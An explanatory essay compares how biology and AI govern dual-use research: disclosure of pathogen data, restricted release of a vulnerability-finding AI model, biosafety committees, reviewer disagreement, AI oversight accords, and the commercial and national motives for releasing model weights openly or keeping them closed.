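The missing sequence accounts for at most part of the delay. The CDC needed the bacteria for its tests, and the department could have sent them to other laboratories without publishing anything. Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, thought it could have done so sooner, perhaps even before the papers came out. He approved of keeping the sequence from the public but not from other researchers, who had to work it out again. He suggested sharing such data confidentially, perhaps through a third party with no stake in the research, or with a disclosure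 deadline, after which the data must become public.

The experts at the Geneva meeting on bird flu had found confidential sharing impractical. It was easier in this case because American law already required laboratories to register before handling this bacterium, so there was a list of suitable recipients. The worst plausible outcome was also less severe. Lewis and colleagues consider the toxin a possible terrorist weapon rather than a global threat, and think at least limited disclosure would have been better.

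### Misuse that exploits trust

Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone and trick a company into sending them money. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the weakness was people's habit of recognising each other by voice. The habit is useful, and no software update can remove it. They think AI misuse will often exploit weaknesses like this, because AI systems do things that people normally do and so can take a person's place in ordinary dealings.

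Some researchers responded to worries about GPT-2 by arguing that warning society would be enough. But people who become suspicious of everything they read will also reject true things. Detection has problems too. To catch fake voices, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers as fake. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. When the Grover team removed the fake articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

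In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, for a significant fraction of AI research, publication would help misuse more than it would help prevent it, and that this would be true more often than in computer security. One reason they gave was that the defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could have made the same discoveries themselves.

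They may have been too pessimistic about fraud. A bank can check a large payment in some other way even if it cannot stop its customers from trusting a familiar voice. According to Anthropic, an AI model helped one bank stop a $1.5 million transfer in 2026 after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank could intervene because the money had to pass through it, whereas there is no similar way to stop a fake news story once people have read it.

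### Giving defenders a head start

The analogy with computer security fits AI that finds software flaws much better, because the weakness is in code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic reported that the model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it added roughly 150 more in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

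OpenAI had given GPT-2 early to researchers who could study its dangers, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to people who could fix the software flaws that made it dangerous. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that participants had verified at least 129,000 flaws by July, a figure Anthropic based on a survey of some participants.

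The results were much poorer for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Flaws had become easy to find, but somebody still had to confirm and repair them. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time. By contrast, businesses using another Anthropic tool on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

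Critics think the programme achieved even less. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, though it used Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which leaves out many of the patches on the dashboard. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. Checking a bad report takes a volunteer's time and may delay a real repair.

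VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. It took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could be just as low if defenders had fixed the important flaws first, so it doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

Outsiders have trouble judging Anthropic's findings because most details are still secret. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later check the details against the fingerprint. A match can prove that Anthropic recorded a finding by a certain date, but not that the finding was correct.

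A head start also ends when attackers get a similar model. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. At that pace, attackers would have a similar model between August and November 2026, although such a large advance may take longer to match. Based on the November figures, most of the reported open-source flaws would still have been unpatched.

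In October Anthropic widened access again, with three levels for vetted security teams. The lowest level covers work such as responding to an attack. Hugging Face had found closed models useless for this in July. In a test of 50 hacking tasks on one model, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams at the lowest level, and none for teams at the next level, where safety depends on choosing the right users.

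AI is also changing the disclosure convention that AI researchers borrowed. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. In November it dropped this delay because secrecy after a patch no longer protected anyone. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* will cut the 90-day limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

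Shorter disclosure deadlines make sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws themselves. They also depend on vendors working faster, which the volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down may not be able to do. If they can't, details will become public before there is a patch, and their users will be in much the same position as people waiting for a vaccine.

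## Who has the power to refuse

People who weigh the harms and benefits of a publication in the same way can still reach different conclusions, so it matters who decides. A biologist planning a risky experiment may need approval from a funder, a university committee and sometimes a government office. A company that can pay to train an AI model can usually decide alone whether to build it and whether to publish the weights. Biology may therefore be stricter simply because more people can say no.

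That explanation works only if those people sometimes do say no, and if a researcher who is turned down can't just ask someone else.

### Asilomar and the biosafety committees

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried about what the resulting organisms might do if they escaped. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that laboratories should match containment to each experiment's estimated risk, and that nobody should attempt the most dangerous experiments yet. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting was about biosafety.

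According to Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a large part of the motive was to avoid regulation by outsiders. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, voted against the recommendations, as did Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the new technique.

The meeting had no power over any of them, but NIH did. In 1976 it issued guidelines based on the recommendations and made them a condition of its grants. Scientists who had voted against the rules now had to follow them if they wanted NIH money.

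The guidelines also established institutional biosafety committees at universities. Each committee must have at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution, and can refuse to allow a genetic engineering experiment. The refusal is binding because a university that ignores it risks its NIH funding.

The guidelines cover genetic engineering, so work with an unaltered pathogen can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to replace them with a policy on all biohazards in laboratory biomedical research, including natural disease agents, toxins and prions. The draft would strengthen the committees and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. It would apply to every project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even if NIH does not fund the project. NIH took comments until 19 October, and the policy would take effect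 six months after the final version appears. NIH cannot compel institutions it does not fund, so it also asked how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily.

Committees need staff to do this work. In the 2024 survey by Gillum and colleagues, 87 of the 392 people who answered a question about staffing (22%) said their institution had one biosafety or biosecurity specialist or none. Even so, about 52% of academic respondents said their institution reviewed experiments for dual-use concerns when federal policy did not require it, compared with 28% of those in commercial organisations.

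### Laws, funders and professional bodies

A laboratory can avoid NIH's conditions by doing without federal money, but it cannot avoid the Federal Select Agent Program. Holders of listed pathogens and toxins must register with the program, and its refusals have the force of criminal law. Gillum and colleagues put the number of listed pathogens and toxins at 68 in 2024.

*Catching Bugs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the programme the mainstay of American biosecurity and suggests it as a precedent for licensing AI systems during development. It also warns against checklist-style rules. Lists would be even harder for an AI regulator to use than they are for a biosecurity regulator, because nobody can list a model before finding out what it can do.

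Funders outside the United States review proposals too. Three large British funders, including the Wellcome Trust, adopted procedures for doing so in 2005. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, covers accidental release as well as deliberate misuse. A funder can withhold only its own money, so a scientist it refuses can apply elsewhere. In the United States, the gain-of-function policy of July 2026 makes this harder by applying to all federal agencies.

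Professional bodies cannot stop an experiment. ABSA International, the association for biosafety professionals, trains and certifies the people who advise the committees. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has a code of ethics and can refuse to publish a paper in its journals. Both help turn general rules into daily laboratory practice, which a government agency could not easily do alone.

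But a scientific society also serves its members, who want to do research and publish it. ASM's objections to the 2026 policy may reflect that interest, though they were right about how ambiguous the wording was. The people with the most to lose from a badly drafted rule often understand it best, so their advice is worth having. But because they have a stake in the rule, they should not have the final say on how strict it is.

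### The journal editors' promise

In February 2003, not long after the anthrax letters, the Journal Editors and Authors Group published its *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. The group accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and said that in such cases "the paper should be modified, or not be published". The signatories were journal editors and scientists, including the editors of *Nature* and *PNAS* and the president of ASM, Ronald Atlas.

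Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the editors' promise as a "pre-emptive strike" against heavy-handed government regulation. The editors also insisted that papers include enough detail for others to reproduce the work. These two commitments conflict in exactly the cases the statement was about, as happened with the bird flu papers eight years later.

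A journal's refusal is also the easiest to get around. Researchers can send a rejected paper to another journal or post it online, so a dangerous paper stays unpublished only if every outlet declines it. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports that publishers and editors discussed this weakness, and their differing definitions of dual-use research, at a meeting the organization convened in September 2025. Some journals rely on earlier checks. Springer, in its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*, asks authors whether their study is subject to dual-use rules and, if so, which authority approved it.

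### How much the checks catch

Journals have seldom used the power they claimed in 2003. According to figures Rappert collected, ASM's journals sent hardly any manuscripts for extra security review, and the Nature group rejected none for dual-use reasons. In a survey described in *One Study, Two Paths*, 5.8% of the journals that replied had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reviews the best-known disputes, over the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox, all of which ended in publication.

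Counting rejections misses some of what editors do. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have several times persuaded authors to cut or change details. More often, according to Imperiale and Casadevall, editors ask for more detail about the safety precautions, publish the paper in full, and add an editorial on why the work is useful. These additions may reassure readers, but they would not hinder anyone who wanted to misuse the paper.

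Funders found just as little cause for concern. Rappert reports that by the end of 2006 the Wellcome Trust had picked out three proposals for extra security scrutiny and judged none a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more, and turned both down because the science was not good enough. Denmark's biosecurity centre, which licenses work with direct weapons potential, had identified no publications of concern.

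The numbers may be low because very little biology is dangerous, or because reviewers fail to notice what is. Scientists may also drop or redesign projects that they expect a committee to refuse, which would keep those refusals out of the count. Nobody has good figures on how often this happens, so the low numbers do not prove that the reviews are useless.

The numbers also depend heavily on the definition. NIH's suspension of about 40 projects in 2025 reflected a broad definition rather than a sudden increase in the danger of American biology.

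### Screening 52,000 preprints

Journal checks do not cover papers that biologists post online first. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 such papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server. They searched these for the names of dangerous agents, certain techniques and terms from official policies, which left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work altered the range of species a pathogen infects. The team flagged any preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

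It flagged 232 of the 1,000. If it had flagged the other 1,361 at the same rate, it would have flagged about 1% of all the preprints. That is roughly 27 times the rate at which the Nature group identified dual-use papers between 2005 and 2008.

This comparison is weak evidence of a serious failure in screening. One criterion is only whether the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic, so an ordinary study of how flu spreads could score highly on it without containing anything useful to an attacker. More preprints were flagged under the three pandemic criteria (142) than under the nine criteria for dual-use research of concern (114).

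The scores also depended on the model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss gave the screened preprints an average score of 0.19 across all criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1's three runs agreed with each other well enough for tentative conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria, and they did not meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any of them. No large group of human experts checked the flags. Sharma and colleagues also looked only at titles and abstracts, but the details that would help someone repeat an experiment are normally in the methods section.

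Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a computer can easily flag papers for people to read, though the list would probably be long and include many false alarms. They do not argue that the flagged papers are dangerous. To find out how much dangerous work the present checks miss, specialists would have to read the full text of a random sample of papers.

The team also proposes that authors declare dual-use content when they post a preprint, and that journals restrict detailed methods to verified researchers while leaving abstracts open. The second proposal is close to what the NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers. It would need an agreed list of recipients, which nobody managed to produce in 2012.

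### When reviewers disagree

Even a reviewer who reads everything has to decide what counts as too risky. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real projects each from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Between 8 and 11 reviewers assessed each project, using questions adapted from US government guidance.

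On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two of eight experts favoured stopping a project that used insects to spread a protective virus among crops, and one of eight favoured stopping another that made the drug psilocybin in bacteria. The experts' estimates of the share of synthetic biology with dual-use potential ranged from 3% to 100%.

American rules require at least five reviewers for such decisions. Greene and colleagues calculated how often five experts chosen at random would include nobody who wanted to stop the project:

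- insect project: (1 − 2/8)⁵ = 23.7%
- psilocybin project: (1 − 1/8)⁵ = 51.3%

One objector is not normally enough to refuse a project. On the same assumptions, only about one five-person panel in ten would start with a majority in favour of stopping the insect project. Discussion could change the members' minds, though Greene and colleagues point out that groups that begin in agreement tend to become more certain.

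All the experts would have let a project on a cockroach-killing fungus continue, and on average they gave it the lowest risk rating. Yet iGEM regards the project as a near miss and introduced new rules on gain-of-function work afterwards. Either the organisers overreacted or the experts missed something, so agreement among reviewers does not prove that they are right.

Real committees probably differ less than the study implies, because its reviewers worked alone and could not question the students, and Greene and colleagues had chosen borderline projects. The percentages are also rough, since some projects received only eight opinions. But Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes a survey in which 59 experts also disagreed widely about the risk of biological weapons. One university might well approve a project that another refuses, which makes biology's system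 less strict than one would expect from the number of committees.

### An AI model's path to release

Far fewer people can refuse permission to an American company developing a large AI model. The table compares the two fields in the United States.

| Who might refuse | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Binding on anyone who takes the money | Usually absent, since companies pay for the largest models themselves |
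| Host institution | Binding decision by a biosafety committee, with outside members | Decision by the developer's own staff and managers |
| Government licence | Binding for listed pathogens and toxins | Absent, apart from export controls |
| Journal or conference | Binding on that outlet only | Binding on that outlet only, and unnecessary for releasing a model |
| Professional body | Advisory | Advisory |

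AI researchers often describe their models in preprints. arXiv, the server most of them use, checks whether a paper is on topic and reads like scholarship, but does not assess how dangerous the model might be. A conference with ethics reviewers can reject the paper, but it cannot make a company take its model down.

The main professional bodies in computing are the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, which also represents engineers. ACM's code of ethics requires members to avoid harm and evaluate the risks of the systems they build, and the IEEE's requires them to put public safety first. Either body can expel a member who breaks its code, but nobody has to belong to one to train a model. Likewise, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) can expel members, but nobody has to belong to it to work in biology. Unlike an AI developer, though, a microbiologist who ignores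 ASM still has to satisfy a biosafety committee.

The nearest equivalent inside an AI company is its safety framework, a document setting out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without particular safeguards. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues judged AI's norms for sharing information less mature than biology's, and recommended that companies set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. Such a board could refuse a release if the company's leaders let it, but its members would be employees, and no outside funder could punish the company for overruling them.

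Wasil and colleagues also discuss the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to decide for everyone when any member can act alone. Suppose five committees must all approve a biology project, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. The project goes ahead 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and each additional committee lowers that chance. If five AI developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of doing so, at least one will publish it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and each additional developer makes publication more likely.

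These figures are invented and assume that each decision is independent. But a biosafety committee and a funder both rely on what the same scientist tells them, so they may make the same mistake. Biology also has a version of the curse, because a paper needs only one willing journal and a scientist may be able to move to a more permissive country.

Governments have some power over AI. In June 2026 an export order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the European Union can order a company to withdraw one. But these powers apply mostly to models that already exist. Companies don't need approval from any American agency before they train a model. The executive order on testing that President Trump signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developers choose to take part (Newsday, 2026). According to *Washington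 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), leading companies accepted a framework for these reviews in August, but the public could not read it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

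The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on some. Each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

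An outside auditor is still better than a company judging itself. The auditor may see test results that the public cannot, and a critical report could embarrass the company or give Congress a reason to act. But the company hires the auditor, who has no legal power to stop a release.

Universities appoint their own biosafety committees, just as AI companies choose their own auditors, but the committees have force because NIH can take away a university's money. The US government does not fund the largest AI models, but it buys AI services and could make a satisfactory audit a condition of its contracts. That would give auditors some of the same force, at least over companies that want government business.

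### Could AI have had an Asilomar?

AI researchers met at Asilomar in January 2017, at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. They produced 23 principles, which thousands of people have signed, but they did not agree to postpone any research. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter that, like Berg's, called for a pause. It asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did.

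Loke's study suggests why. It started with 20 possible examples of researchers or companies trying to govern a technology themselves, and looked closely at the six most like AI. The two most successful were Asilomar and the effort by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. Five conditions seemed to help: an obvious risk, the threat of government regulation, a small field, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from respected scientists. Loke warns that the ratings are subjective and that many of the cases come from biotechnology, so these are plausible conditions more than a tested theory.

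When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, the risk was not obvious, regulation was a distant prospect, and even students could build such a model. Some well-known researchers opposed the decision, and no gatekeeper backed it with a rule that other developers had to follow.

The conditions are better now. AI models can find serious software flaws, governments are openly considering controls, and only a few companies can build the most capable systems. Six of those companies signed the accord, but the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models did not, and an American agreement does not bind them.

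The most promising gatekeepers would be companies that developers depend on, such as chip makers, cloud providers and large customers. Loke notes that big pharmaceutical companies used their buying power to press DNA manufacturers to screen orders. In AI, though, some of the likely gatekeepers benefit when more models reach more people. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, organised the July letter in favour of open weights.

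Biologists also gave up less at Asilomar than some AI developers would under a similar agreement. According to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, the thinking that came out of the 1975 meeting equated physical containment with safety. Scientists could do most of their experiments in a suitable laboratory and publish the results as before. A company can contain a model by keeping its weights on a guarded server, but then it cannot publish them. Developers of closed models could accept that rule without changing much, but developers of open models would have to stop releasing their weights.

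## Commercial and national reasons for opening or closing

A rule against publishing weights would barely affect developers that keep their models closed, but it would force developers of open models to abandon their whole strategy. That makes it hard to tell how far each side's safety arguments reflect its interests. Biologists have interests too, but theirs mostly favour publication, because they get credit, grants and promotion for a finding only once other people can read it. AI companies may be more willing than biologists to restrict their work simply because they can sell access to what they don't publish.

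### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. But this promise was conditional on safety. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the founders as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

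A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Elon Musk, his fellow founder, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the results, but that OpenAI did not need to share the science. He still considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, after Musk had sued the company for abandoning its mission. The email shows that OpenAI's early openness was partly self-interested, and that its leaders planned to restrict publication years before they had a product to protect.

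In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. In March 2019, a month after it withheld the full GPT-2 model, it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. From then on, OpenAI might also sell any model it withheld.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method as well as its weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons. Sutskever told the business magazine Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become an important reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

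His account fits what OpenAI withheld. Someone who wants to misuse GPT-4 learns little of use from its size or the number of chips that trained it, but a rival company would learn a good deal. However, people who fear a race to build dangerous models can regard slowing down rivals as a safety measure. Secrecy then serves both the leading company's commercial interests and safety, so studying the decision can't show which of the two motivated it.

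OpenAI also spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it. This is better evidence of concern about safety than the secrecy is, because it delayed sales, although some of the work also improved the product.

### Why give a model away?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the chance to be its only seller, but it can gain in other ways. Programmers who build on the model become familiar with the company's technology, and the company can adopt their improvements. Researchers often prefer to work where they can make their work public. A free model also limits what rivals can charge for theirs. All this suits a company that makes its money from something else, such as advertising, chips or cloud computing.

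Meta is the clearest case. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that releasing its Llama models "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta did not depend on selling access to them (Fortune, 2025). The Llama 2 licence also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, so its largest competitors could not use the model freely. In public, Meta put more weight on safety. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, it told Fortune (2023) that thousands of outside developers would find and help solve the model's problems. Sutskever had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise".

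By July 2025 Zuckerberg was citing safety as a reason to be careful about what Meta opened. The company launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights, according to TechCentral.ie. On 10 August it changed direction again, releasing a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support.

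In October Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms". *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who represented Meta at the launch, gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its best technology.

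A purely commercial company might well behave like this, giving away its second-best model and selling the best, but so might a cautious one, because the most capable model is usually also the most dangerous. Test results showing that Muse Wonder could do something harmful that Muse Spark could not would be evidence for caution. When Kitson wrote, Meta had not published even ordinary performance figures for Muse Wonder.

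Chinese developers have somewhat different reasons for releasing open models. Webster notes that the attention DeepSeek won in 2025 showed start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff. American chip controls leave Chinese companies short of computing power, so they struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model for customers. Alibaba has another reason, because people who use its open Qwen models may buy its cloud services.

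These reasons for openness could weaken. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, that each generation of models costs more to train, which makes it more tempting to sell access instead of releasing models openly. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models. Asia Society's account of the conference, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, cautions that the agreement on openness "may be less durable" than they think.

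### What China and the United States want

On 17 July 2026 Xi (2026), China's president, opened that conference with a speech that made four recommendations about AI. The first was to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and the second was to keep AI secure and controllable. He ended by calling for measures to prevent a loss of control. Webster traces the pairing of openness and security to a principle Xi stated in 2014, that development and security depend on each other, and concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them.

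Open models give China influence abroad. Schaefer calls their popularity a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology, especially among developing countries that cannot afford the leading American models. But a government that wants other countries to depend on its models may also want to be able to withhold them. Nine days before the speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) had reported that officials had discussed limiting such access with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

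China then proposed its export controls in October. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave a safety reason, the danger that people would use AI to write malicious code and attack important infrastructure. The draft would also restrict some technologies involving disease-causing microorganisms, so China would be using the same measure in both fields. But it also covers solar cell manufacturing, which suggests that the ministry was considering China's industrial lead as well as misuse. A Straits Times commentary, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), describes the draft as a reminder that Beijing could cut off the supply. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies had said in July that it was unclear whether such restrictions would come from worry about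 the systems themselves or about leaking know-how.

American policy has a similar mixture. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged open models because they might become global standards, and it wanted those standards to be American. The companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights made the same appeal. In the copy on Microsoft's website, they stress how much the US military and federal agencies already rely on open-source software.

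The administration has been less welcoming to Chinese models. In late July 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek but did not publish the order until October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security cited data protection and the risk of malware. Data protection is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to the company, but a much weaker reason to avoid the weights, which an agency could run on its own servers.

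Neither government, then, treats openness as simply safe or dangerous. Each likes it better when its own companies are the ones supplying the models.

### What biologists gain from publishing

Academic biologists usually have no product to sell. Their careers depend on credit for discoveries, which goes to whoever publishes first. A biologist who withholds a result may lose that credit to a competitor, and has no publication to show the committee that decides on the next grant. So when virologists argued in 2012 that the bird flu papers should be published in full, their career interests also favored openness, just as OpenAI's commercial interests and safety concerns would later both favor withholding its work.

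Biology also has many commercial restrictions. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for 20 years, but the owner has to publish how it works. A trade secret keeps the knowledge itself private. The American company Myriad Genetics, which tests for inherited cancer risk, stopped contributing to a public database of gene variants in 2004 and built its own collection. Neither kind of restriction depends much on how dangerous the knowledge is, so a company may keep a harmless test secret while a university publishes an experiment on a deadly virus.

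Ownership can cause disputes even in an emergency. In 2012 a doctor in Saudi Arabia sent a sample from a patient with an unknown illness to the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, where Fouchier worked. The laboratory identified the MERS coronavirus and applied for a patent. Saudi officials complained that this had slowed the response to the disease, and Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, said that intellectual property must not stop countries from protecting their people. The centre denied causing any delay and said it supplied the virus free to public health researchers.

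### Indonesia's virus samples

The argument over MERS repeated an older one about flu. For decades, countries had sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories run by WHO, which tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers. The countries received no payment and no guarantee of vaccine.

By early 2007 more people had died of H5N1 in Indonesia than anywhere else. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. Indonesia probably could not have afforded the vaccine. It stopped sending samples to WHO's laboratories, which then could not properly check whether the virus was becoming resistant to drugs or better at infecting people, so the whole world would have less warning of a pandemic. Supari later alleged that the United States might use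 such samples to make weapons, which American officials denied. Her complaint about vaccines was much stronger and did not depend on that allegation.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation. Countries agreed to share flu viruses with pandemic potential through WHO's laboratory network. In return, manufacturers that use the network pay half its running costs, and vaccine makers promise benefits such as reserving part of their production for WHO in a pandemic.

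About six months later, the NSABB recommended cutting details from the bird flu papers. Fouchier's team had worked from an Indonesian virus, so Indonesia, which had just agreed to share its viruses again, might have had to apply to foreign officials for the details of research on one of them. This helps explain why a plan that seemed modest in Washington looked much worse when WHO's experts discussed it in Geneva in February 2012.

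The journals published both papers, so nobody knows whether withholding them would have led countries to stop sharing. But Indonesia had already stopped sharing once over a smaller grievance than secrecy, so the board's majority had good reason to worry. AI developers who keep a model closed have no such obligation to other countries, because no country supplied the model.

### Is safety an excuse for closing?

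Many supporters of open models think closed developers exaggerate the danger to hold back competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible but agrees that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

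A conclusion isn't false just because a company benefits from it, and the evidence that released weights cannot be recalled is the same whoever presents it. The company's interest matters more when outsiders have to take its word for something, such as the results of unpublished tests.

OpenAI's behaviour in July 2026 gave the critics some support. On 22 July, Axios described it as sharing Anthropic's position against open models, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that by 27 July it had signed the letter defending them. Public pressure probably explains such a quick change, since no new evidence about the danger of open models does. However, OpenAI could also have supported both open weights and stricter testing.

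Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban that would have protected his company from Chinese competition, which counts in his favour. But the measures he preferred would slow some of the same competitors, and they include compulsory tests that a rich company can easily afford. On Anthropic's website, he welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which partly answers the objection about small companies.

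### Is openness an excuse for avoiding responsibility?

Open developers face the opposite accusation, that they talk about freedom to avoid the work of supervising a product. Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer doesn't have to monitor them, answer their complaints or close their accounts. Open licences commonly state that the developer offers the model "as is" and accepts no liability for what happens.

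Kitson links Meta's strategy to the European Union's lighter rules for some open models. Those rules are probably not a large part of the explanation, because the commercial limits in Meta's licence may disqualify its models from the lighter treatment.

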